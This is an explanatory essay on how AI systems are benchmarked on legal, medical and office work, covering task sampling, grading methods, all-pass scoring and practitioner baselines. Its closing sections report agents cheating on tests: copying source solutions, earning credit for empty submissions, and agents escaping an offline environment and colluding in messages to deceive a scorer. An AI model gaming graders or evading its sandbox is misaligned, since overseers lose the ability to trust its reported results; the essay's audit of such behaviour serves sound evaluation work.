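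Once the tasks have weights, evaluators can divide the work into strata, for example by kind of task, area of law and type of client, and draw real examples at random from each. This ensures that the sample includes rare kinds of work. If trust accounts make up 2% of a firm's jobs, a simple random sample of 100 jobs has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none. The evaluators could instead draw 20 trust-account jobs and 80 others, then weight the results by each group's share of the firm's work. Suppose a system does 72 of the 80 ordinary jobs well and 8 of the 20 trust-account jobs. Its raw score is 80%, but its estimated success rate across the firm's work is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 40%, or 89%. The firm would also learn that the system did 12 of the 20 trust-account jobs badly, which is probably more useful than either average.

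### Tasks chosen because they were available

Few benchmark developers work this way. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their tasks from datasets that happened to be accessible, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. Only 17.1% sampled at random from a defined set of possible tasks, even for part of the benchmark. More than half used at least some targeted sampling, in which developers define the range of tasks and then pick from it deliberately. This can work well if the developers know the job.

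Taking tasks from convenient sources can make a benchmark less representative in ways that are often hard to see from the tasks themselves. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so scores on it would not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

In medicine, the convenient source of tasks is usually an exam. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) judged 37 of 56 medical benchmarks insufficiently diverse or representative, and found that developers preferred ready-made exam questions to data that reflect clinical work. A language model proposed the ratings and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them, so practicing doctors might have rated the benchmarks differently.

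### Where agent benchmarks concentrate

Agents are easiest to test on work that a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how far this has skewed the field. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compared them with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, including some for which it has no task data. To save money, they cut the set they analyzed to 10,288 tasks, mostly by taking only a few hundred from each large benchmark.

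They built two classifications from O\*NET. One sorts work into domains, starting with 23 job families such as legal or management occupations. The other consists of 41 activities that occur across occupations, such as getting information. They call these activities skills. The language model GPT-5 read each benchmark task and listed every domain and skill it involved. A second model classified each occupational task as mainly digital or mainly physical.

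Computer and mathematical work, including programming, dominated the benchmarks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of American employment. Management work is 88% digital by this estimate but received 1.4% of the examples, and legal work is about 70% digital but received 0.3%. Law employs fewer than 1% of American workers, so its share would be small in any case. But 0.3% of the 19,179 entries is only about 58, and the same example can presumably be counted under several job families.

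The classification is imperfect. Wang and colleagues report that in a random sample of 90 examples, two human annotators and the model agreed about 91% of the time on domains and 89% on skills. Their appendix describes a somewhat different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreement was 92% and 93%. The students graded labels that the model had already assigned, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had labeled the examples themselves. Some cases are also ambiguous. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could belong under media or computing. Because there are so few legal examples, a small rate of mislabeling elsewhere could multiply or erase law's share, but the rate would have to be far larger to make law a well-tested field.

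Together, the benchmarks covered 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%) but only 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). The gap arises because the activities are part of nearly every job. A hundred tasks from one accounts department could involve getting information, analyzing data, coordinating with colleagues and a dozen other activities, yet cover only one or two job families. Even GDPval, a collection of office assignments that covered more activities than any other benchmark, covered fewer than half of the job families.

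Broad skill coverage is also easy to achieve, because one example is enough for a skill to count. Most of O\*NET's activities do not specify whether people do them in person or on a screen, so a typed exercise can count toward an activity that workers mostly do face to face. For example, the 263 tasks in *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) cover all 35 skills in O\*NET's separate skills list, but negotiation appears as scenarios with several parties. In the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, getting information and working with computers accounted for a disproportionate share of the examples, while interacting with other people accounted for very little.

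Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data to AI developers, published a similar map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*, in October 2026. Mercor has a commercial interest in gaps in existing tests, and its map includes its own benchmarks. Mercor used a language model to match the prompts in 29 benchmarks to O\*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this standard, the benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, 5 of 7 in law, and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

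Law appears much better covered on Mercor's map than in the earlier study, mainly because the two studies count different things. On Mercor's map, five matching prompts are enough to cover a legal occupation, even if the benchmarks also contain thousands of programming tasks. The two studies also used different lists of benchmarks, and Mercor limited how many it took from each job family. The prompts matched many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

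Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. That figure is probably too high. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks lowers measured coverage, and it left out benchmarks that leading models had already mastered. The figure also depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task. However, one prompt can count toward several tasks, which raises measured coverage.

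### Why a covered task does not cover an occupation

Mercor's 208 covered occupations contain 924 covered tasks, an average of between four and five each. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks for an average occupation. So even for occupations the map shows as covered, the benchmarks typically include less than a quarter of the tasks O\*NET lists.

A standard that requires only one task is very easy to meet. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) found that 93% of 872 occupations contain at least one task that earlier researchers had labeled as exposed to AI, but one exposed task doesn't show that AI can do the whole occupation. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a benchmark can be named after a whole profession even if it samples only a small fraction of the work.

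Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't make a test more representative. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), one occupation has a score of 0.93 from 13 tasks that involve one of its six relevant work activities. Another has a score of 0.83 from 117 tasks that involve only one of its ten. The second score is more precise, but it doesn't measure performance on the other nine activities.

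Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even about the work they represent. Suppose a system attempts five tasks drawn at random from an occupation and succeeds on all five. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.55. A system that fails on 45% of such tasks would therefore still get a perfect result about one time in twenty, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is only about 55%. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise the bound to about 86%, and ruling out rare errors would take far more tasks.

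The bound applies only to work like the sampled tasks. If all five were residential leases, the system probably drafts more than 55% of similar leases well. Suppose leases make up a fifth of a lawyer's tasks and nobody has tested the rest. The lower bound on the success rate across all the lawyer's work is then 0.2 × 55%, or 11%. The true rate may be much higher, but showing that would take evidence beyond the five leases.

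### Work that self-contained tasks leave out

Some work never becomes a benchmark task, so better sampling can't make a benchmark represent it. A self-contained task supplies the facts, states the question and ends when the system hands in an answer. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that a task that looks suitable for AI may still depend on physical access, real-time interaction or responsibility for the outcome.

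Mercor's APEX-1 benchmark tests AI systems on the work of a "big law associate" and a "primary care physician", among other jobs. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, each task is a single exchange based on text and reference files. *Family Medicine Physicians*, a page in the US government's career guide My Next Move, lists collecting medical histories, performing tests and giving treatment among a family doctor's tasks. Answering written questions from a prepared file is a small part of that job. The legal tasks also leave out work that most new lawyers do, such as interviewing clients and negotiating.

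Hua and colleagues suggest that benchmark developers record each task's content and its setting, meaning the materials and tools supplied, the system's role, and the point in the workflow where the system starts. They compare reviewing a grant from a prepared dossier with having to find the documents in an archive. Whoever prepared the dossier has already decided what evidence is relevant, which may have been the harder part.

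Simulation can put some of this work back.

| Part of the work | In a self-contained task | What simulation can add | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | The prompt supplies the facts | A client or patient who reveals facts only when asked | The full range of frightened, confused or evasive people |
| Examining a patient | The case gives the findings | Findings that appear only if the system requests the right examination | Carrying out the examination |
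| Negotiating | The system writes a plan or one reply | An opponent who answers back and has hidden limits | Real money and a continuing relationship |
| Noticing an unasked question | The prompt states the question | A problem in the files that nobody mentions | Problems the designers did not foresee |
| Declining a case | The task assumes that the system will accept | Requests with a conflict of interest, mixed in with ordinary ones | Pressure to keep a paying client |

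Medical developers have built several simulations of this kind. Chen and colleagues mention benchmarks in which a system makes a series of clinical decisions, including AgentClinic. In AgentClinic, one language model plays the patient and another reports test results, so the system being tested has to ask for the information it needs. This tests whether the system asks about a patient's travel or requests an abdominal examination, but not whether it could feel a mass in the abdomen, which a text-only system can't do.

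For law and other office work, Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes a benchmark in which agents use documents, email, chat and a calendar to complete tasks that would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. The agent has to find the relevant facts, which may be scattered across a file system. It could find an old email showing that the firm already represents the other side, if the developers had planted one. To test whether the agent would ask a client about something missing from the files, developers also need a person or a model to play the client and reply.

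Simulated people introduce errors of their own. A model playing a tenant may reveal the crucial fact at the first vague question, whereas a real tenant may not know that it matters. Evaluators can check for this by comparing simulated interviews with recordings of real ones. They can also base hidden problems on actual malpractice claims instead of inventing them, so that at least some are problems that surprised a professional.

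A test of whether a system declines the right work needs many ordinary requests as well as ones it should refuse. Otherwise a system could score perfectly by refusing everything. Evaluators should base the proportions on a real firm's intake records or, if they oversample the requests that should be refused, correct for it as with the trust accounts.

If simulation can't reproduce part of the work, the developer can leave that part out of the claim. Testing a medical system only on written findings might support the claim that it suggests good diagnoses to a doctor who has already examined the patient. That would still be a valuable product, but it would depend on the doctor's examination.

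## Scoring professional work and comparing it with practitioners

Most professional work has no answer key. Two good lawyers with the same instructions, for example, will write different leases. Evaluators mainly use three methods to judge the quality of such work. In rubric scoring, a grader adds up points for the criteria that the work meets. All-pass scoring also uses a rubric, but it counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. In a blind pairwise comparison, a grader reads two pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them and picks the better one.

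These methods can disagree about the same work. Suppose a lease rubric has 20 criteria. Draft A fails one because it sets the rent above the legal limit, and draft B fails three because of formatting faults. With equal weights, A scores 95% and B scores 85%. A lawyer who noticed the rent would prefer B, but one reading quickly might well choose A. Under all-pass scoring, both drafts fail. Giving the rent criterion enough weight would put B ahead, but only if the rubric's author had recognized how much the rent mattered.

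### How far graders agree

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the evidence on grading written legal answers. In a 1968 experiment, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect consistency, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. This matches the standard formula, which gives the average of *k* graders a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) if one grader has reliability *r*. By this formula, reaching 0.9 would take seven professors per essay. Legal benchmarks that use expert graders often have about three, which would give 0.81.

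Rubrics can make grading more consistent. On a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. But a rubric that gives credit for only one of two defensible solutions can lead graders to agree on the wrong mark.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many developers now have a language model apply the rubric. These AI judges can do much better when given material written for the specific task. In one study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without the sample solution and point scheme. These materials raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by a version of kappa, which corrects for chance. But the same materials lowered the agreement of the slightly newer GPT-5.1.

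An AI judge can make large errors even with good grading materials. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded three AI-written judgments from a Polish exam for members of a procurement appeals board. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it awarded 85, 88 and 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores between 8 and 37. The study covers only three scripts and an old model, so it can't establish how often AI judges fail, but it shows how badly one can misgrade work that looks competent.

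High agreement can also be misleading. If a system's work meets 96% of the criteria, a judge that marks every criterion as met will agree with a perfect grader 96% of the time, even though it detects no failures. Its kappa would be zero. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 AI judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points.

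On a benchmark of American legal research, AI judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the attorneys themselves. This doesn't show that the judges were better than the attorneys, because a majority vote can cancel out individual mistakes. A fourth attorney might also have agreed more with the majority than with any one colleague. A fair test would measure how well the AI judge and each attorney agree with the same group of other attorneys.

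A majority view can also hide reasonable disagreement. In a study of Thai bar exam answers, three examiners split over how to read an unclear grading rule. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

### Rubrics and preferences on the same legal work

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics directly with preferences in *JudgmentBench*. They used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, which former large-firm lawyers wrote for Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

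The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task they graded, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level, and either scored them all against Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

Preferences matched the intended order of quality much better than rubric scores did. Lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of pairs, but it scored higher on the rubric in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. When Yang and colleagues pooled the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric scores.

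The correlations make the gap look larger than the percentages do, because pooling preferences cancels out individual errors. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 preferences. If 17 lawyers each have an independent two-thirds chance of being right, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. An evaluator who can afford only one lawyer per task should pay more attention to the 66.9% figure.

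Length explains part of the result. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues generated new lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers made 300 new comparisons. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original versions of these pairs, but won only 43.7% of the new ones. Suppose that quality adds *Q* to the win rate and that length adds *L* when the excellent answer is longer and subtracts *L* when it is shorter. Then

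0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437,

so *L* is about 13 percentage points and *Q* about 7. On this model, length accounts for roughly two-thirds of the original advantage over chance, though the estimate is imprecise. Some of that may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful analysis.

The intended order is open to question because it reflects what the prompts asked for. An experienced attorney judged the differences realistic, but nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers were legally better. When Yang and colleagues compared answers criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Harvey's rubrics may have been too coarse, or the answers may have covered much the same required points and differed mainly in depth and style, in which case similar scores were appropriate.

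Preferences are a good way to choose between two systems, but they can't show whether either is good enough to use. Yang and colleagues turned them into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *θ* and sets the probability that A beats B at

e^*θ*(A) / (e^*θ*(A) + e^*θ*(B)).

Adding the same number to every strength in the pairwise comparison model leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no fixed point that could serve as a pass mark. A preference also doesn't show what was wrong with the losing draft, and a rubric is better for that purpose even if it ranks drafts poorly.

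Eight AI graders also recovered the intended order better from preferences than from rubrics, but they were still a weak substitute for the lawyers. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics.

### Three legal results that seem to conflict

Published comparisons give very different impressions of AI's legal ability. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, found that professors mostly preferred AI answers to those of other professors. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, published two reports in 2025 in which legal AI tools beat lawyers at some tasks and lost at others. Harvey later released its Legal Agent Benchmark, and *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that every model tested completed under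 10% of the tasks.

| | Stanford study | Vals reports | Harvey's first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Short answers to 40 questions a contracts student might ask | Document tasks (February) and legal research questions (October) | Legal documents prepared from a file of materials |
| Scoring | Blind pairwise preference | Partial credit | All-pass |
| Human comparison | 16 contracts professors | Practicing lawyers | None reported |
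| Result | AI won about 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons | Questions about documents: best tool 95%, lawyers 70%. Marking up contracts: lawyers 80%, best tool 65%. Research: AI 74–78%, lawyers 69% | Best model completed 7.1% of tasks |

The results differ partly because the studies test different kinds of work. A student's question about contract law takes a few paragraphs to answer and draws on settled material. An agent working on one of Harvey's tasks may have to read a folder of contracts, find the clauses that matter and write a report for a deal team. The kind of work also seems to matter within a single study, since the tools Vals tested did best at finding information in documents and worse at changing a contract's wording.

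The scoring rules matter at least as much. An AI answer that contains a mistake can still beat a professor's worse answer. Harvey's all-pass rule, under which a single mistake fails an answer, would fail both. Grupen and colleagues report no lawyers' scores, so their results don't show that the models did worse than lawyers. The lawyers in the Vals reports earned about 50% to 80% of the available credit. If lawyers met a similar share of Harvey's criteria, they would complete almost no tasks under all-pass scoring.

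### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

Harvey's benchmark has about 75,000 criteria for 1,200 tasks, or roughly 62 per task. If a system meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a task with probability *p*⁶². A system could therefore meet about 96% of the criteria and still complete only one task in ten.

The newest results are close to that level on criteria but much better on tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led on November 19, 2026, meeting 96.3% of criteria and completing 27.1% of tasks. Two of Meta's models, Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open, each completed 25.0%. The standard error on the top score is about 4 percentage points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. Harvey's first results used earlier tasks and a different testing setup, so some of the rise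 from 7.1% may not reflect better models.

If Gemini's misses were independent and these tasks also had about 62 criteria each, it would have completed about 10% of them. It completed more than that, so its misses must cluster. One reason is that a single mistake can affect several criteria. An agent that overlooks an amendment to a contract will probably get the date, the notice period and the advice wrong together. Another is that tasks vary in difficulty. A system that meets 99.5% of criteria on half the tasks and 93% on the other half averages about 96%, but would complete 37% of the tasks even if its misses within each task were independent. Gemini missed about 2.3 criteria per task on average, or about three for each task it failed.

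Small grading errors also have large effects under this rule. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria, flawless work will pass all 62 only 54% of the time. Before the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no system could meet. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to complete. A lenient judge, by contrast, passes work that should fail. Vals AI averages the task pass rates from two AI judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This limits the influence of either judge but does not correct errors that both make.

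Work that meets every criterion may still contain a serious mistake that the rubric's author didn't think of. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore adds a check for hallucinations, which are statements that the source documents don't support. A task scores zero if the work contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads this version, at 20.8% of tasks. The table compares three models that appear in both sets of results.

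| Model | Vals AI: tasks completed | Artificial Analysis: tasks completed | Artificial Analysis: criteria met | Serious hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |

GPT-6.2 Astra comes last of the three on the Vals leaderboard and first on the other. The two organizations use different judges and setups, so the hallucination check may not explain the whole change in ranking. But the check clearly matters, because another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of criteria, more than Astra for Law did, but completed only 8.9% of tasks, with 1.68 serious hallucinations per task.

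Whether one missed criterion should fail a piece of work depends on how much harm the miss would do and who would catch it. A wrong filing deadline can lose the case, and a reviewing lawyer may not notice it without redoing the research, while a missing heading takes a minute to fix. All-pass scoring treats the two alike, which makes sense only if every criterion is essential or the work goes out without review. For most uses, I expect a mixed rule to be more informative. Under that rule, work fails if it misses any critical criterion and earns partial credit on the rest. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of tasks on which a system missed at most one or two criteria. That figure is useful to a firm whose lawyers will correct the draft, but it doesn't show whether the missed criteria were critical.

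### Physician-written rubrics in medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and are weighted differently. Responses lose points for harmful content.

AI judges apply the rubrics, and some evidence suggests they do it acceptably. Nagl reports that on 34 criteria physicians had agreed were important, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians matched each other's. Agreement may be lower on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations. Physicians agree only moderately on some medical judgments. When they scored the clinical reasoning in trainees' notes with a tool called IDEA, reliability ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. A revised version reached 0.84, so some of the disagreement came from the tool.

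Under weighted scoring, a response can still make up for a dangerous omission by earning points elsewhere. For example, if a patient describes crushing chest pain, the rubric might give 10 points for advising an ambulance and 20 for everything else. A response that never mentions an ambulance could then score 67%. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score whenever a response misses a safety-critical item, however good the rest is.

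A study by Ismail and colleagues shows how an average score can hide the failures that matter most. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. Five deliberately hard scenarios can't establish how often models fail in ordinary care.

Most of these rubrics score the answer, and a doctor can reach the right diagnosis by poor reasoning. MedR-Bench, with 1,453 cases, and MedThink-Bench, with 500 questions, go further by comparing a model's written steps with reference reasoning. Jiang and colleagues find several abilities that existing tools barely measure:

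- **Replacing old information.** A later note may cancel an earlier diagnosis, and a good reader stops relying on it. The main benchmark for reasoning over time tests whether models keep events in order, but not whether they recognize that one record has replaced another.
- **Keeping the right degree of doubt.** In a study of 1,200 clinical documents, models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. Some turned a possible finding into a definite one.
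- **Responding to a changed fact.** One benchmark uses pairs of cases in which a single detail changes the correct diagnosis, but it covers only maternal and child health.
- **Giving the real reasons.** A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. When researchers deleted reasoning steps one at a time on multiple-choice questions, only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. A deleted step may simply have repeated another, so this doesn't prove that the other 90% were decoration.

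An AI system's explanation of its answer matters more if doctors will use it to decide whether to trust the answer, and less if a hospital only needs correct answers and has tested them thoroughly.

### Requirements that the score never checks

Automated tests can grade software by running it, but they also check only what they were written to check. Hua and colleagues audited APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor. In one task, an agent must write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests confirm that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded users with the original file.

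Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to see whether the tests would catch them. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. Adding one check that compared the uploaded rows with the source made all three fail, while the correct solution still passed.

Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in which agents connect different services. The tests checked all the content that should have come from the source data in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. An agent could therefore alter source data and still pass in 13 of the 25 tasks. They confirmed this for two tasks by running scripts and inferred it for the rest from the test code. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25, a kappa of 0.73. The audit shows that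 wrong work can pass, but not how often any AI system has passed that way.

Hua and colleagues call a missing check an evaluation gap if the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims require what it would have checked. The upload task told the agent to upload the local file, so failing to check the file's contents is a gap. The developer should add the check or claim less for the benchmark.

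A scope boundary is a limit on what a benchmark was designed to measure. Hua and colleagues give an example from GDPval, whose graders compare AI and expert work on office assignments. One assignment is to create a risk assessment tool for reviewing grants. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve and archive the tool, but neither the assignment nor the benchmark's claims mention these steps. The score can be a valid measure of the document's quality and misleads only if someone cites it as evidence that the system can run a grant review. Supporting that broader claim requires evidence from a different kind of task, whereas adding tests can close an evaluation gap.

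### What makes a practitioner baseline fair

A practitioner baseline is the performance of human professionals on the same tasks as the AI system, under stated conditions. It should be drawn from the people who would otherwise do the work, and their individual results matter as well as the average. In the Stanford study, the professors' win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%, so the best professor was roughly level with them. The professors also flagged answers that might mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, and the rate for each professor's own answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%. If the professor with the highest rate is left out and the rest are weighted equally, the average is still about 10%, so one person does not explain the gap.

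Practitioners also need the time and motivation they would have on the job. A professor writing an answer for a study may take less care than one answering their own student. Evaluators can tie pay to quality, record how long people take, and compare that with the time they would normally spend. They should also report the system's time and cost. The best model in Harvey's first results took about 22 minutes and cost about $51 per task.

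Access to tools and information can favor either side. Salinas and colleagues asked for answers that didn't refer to any particular course, which made them comparable but removed context a professor would normally use. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers also matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. Longer answers still won more often, although length and other features of the writing explained only part of the AI systems' lead. In the October 2025 Vals report, the lawyers worked without generative AI. That fairly tests whether a tool beats an unaided lawyer, but a firm whose lawyers already use AI needs to compare the new tool with how they work now.

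Whoever chooses the tasks can bias the comparison even when the grading is fair. The Stanford professors wrote the questions, so it is unlikely that the researchers picked ones that suited AI. In the February 2025 Vals report, vendors could choose which tasks to enter, so the report may leave out a tool's weakest areas. Harvey wrote its own benchmark, and Grupen and colleagues conclude from the results that law firms will need systems that combine several models, which is what Harvey sells. They may be right, but a buyer should want to see the same result on tasks that someone else chose.

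Harvey's benchmark most needs its own human baseline. Lawyers who normally do this work could attempt a random sample of the private tasks with their usual tools and deadlines. The same judges could then grade the lawyers' and AI systems' documents together, with names removed. If the lawyers met the all-pass standard on 80% of the tasks, the best system's 27% would be a serious shortfall. If they met it on 15%, the standard would be stricter than the one lawyers meet in practice.

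## Checking how a score was earned and whether it can be repeated

A system can satisfy a rubric without having the skill the test was meant to measure. If its training data included a benchmark's reference leases, it could reproduce them and score well, yet be unable to draft a lease for an unfamiliar building. Evaluators have to rule out other explanations for a high score before treating it as evidence of competence. The table lists the main alternative explanations, with a check for each.

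| Other explanation | How it could raise a lease-drafting score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items seen in training | The system reproduces a lease it was trained on | Write new requests after training ends and keep them private |
| Answers found during the test | It finds the graders' model lease in a folder or online | Read the record of the run, then repeat the task with the source removed |
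| Faulty grading | Graders accept any document with the right headings | Submit blank and deliberately wrong leases |
| Cues in the question format | In a multiple-choice version, the right clause is usually the longest | Hide the question, or reorder and replace the options |
| Recognition of the test | It takes more care with requests that look like a test | Mix test requests with real ones and compare the results with ordinary use |

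### Answers seen in training or found during the test

Suppose 60 of the 200 lease requests in the earlier example had appeared in the training data with good answers, and graders accepted all 60 of those drafts. The other 110 acceptances then came from the remaining 140 requests, so the best estimate for new requests is 79% rather than 85%. A developer can search its training data for test items, as OpenAI did before GPT-4 took the bar exam, but a search can miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't search the data. Writing new requests is a better check, provided they are no harder than the old ones. Lawyers who have seen neither set could attempt both to compare their difficulty.

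An agent with internet access can also look up answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination when the agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real setting. The second condition is particularly important in law, where looking things up is part of the job. An agent asked to predict the outcome of an appeal should search for similar cases. But if the court has already decided the appeal, the agent may find the ruling itself, which a lawyer advising the client before the decision could not have seen.

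Cutting off internet access helps, but agents have found ways around it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

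### Auditing the record of a run

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind discussed here. It examined 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks. A trace is the record of one run, including the agent's messages, searches and changes to files. The audit's tool, HackDetect, uses a language model to judge whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. A run counts as misleading only if the shortcut affected the credited work, so a run in which the agent opens an answer file but does not use it is not counted.

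By the published counts, HackDetect found misleading credit in 431 traces, or 18%, but 331 of these came from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Agents there had mostly found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. The tool found no misleading credit in five groups totaling 820 traces. Five other groups contained only traces already flagged as suspicious, so their rates don't show how common shortcuts are on those benchmarks.

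The Frontier Science audit also covered only runs that had passed. Two models together passed 494 of 960 attempts (51%). HackDetect attributed 67% of the passes to shortcuts, which leaves 163 clean passes, or 17% of all attempts. The models might have passed some of the other questions without shortcuts if they hadn't found the paper, so their true ability could be well above 17%.

To test HackDetect, Shao and colleagues labeled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand. The tool flagged 31, and 29 of those were copied solutions, a precision of 0.94. It caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions, a recall of 0.76, though with so few traces the true recall could plausibly be from about 0.61 to 0.87. Three more traces contained answers that the model had apparently memorized, and the tool flagged none of them. Shao and colleagues treat memorization as outside its scope. A recited answer leaves little in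 a trace for any auditor to find, so evaluators still need new test items even if they read traces.

The high precision may not carry over to benchmarks where shortcuts are rare. HackDetect also flagged 2 of the 12 solutions that agents had worked out without a shortcut. If it wrongly flagged the same share of clean runs on a benchmark where 50 of 1,000 passing runs used a shortcut, it would catch about 38 of the 50 but also flag about 158 of the 950 clean runs. Only about a fifth of its findings would then be correct. It probably does better than that, because it flagged none of the 820 traces in the five clean groups and matched all 21 human labels on another benchmark. Even so, a person should read the flagged runs before anyone withdraws a score.

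Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first score is the one earned with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. They found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, on a scale where 1 is full marks. The largest came from an empty submission that received full credit.

These figures come from five selected comparisons. In each, a shortcut had worked and a score without it was available. The figures don't show how much benchmark scores are inflated on average, which also depends on how often agents use the shortcuts. If 4% of runs on a benchmark used a shortcut that raised their scores by 0.6, the average score would rise by only 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, though that could still change the order of two systems with close scores.

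### How often agents cheat

Published cheating rates can help evaluators decide how closely to check a system. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are quite uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among systems with similar rates is unclear, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

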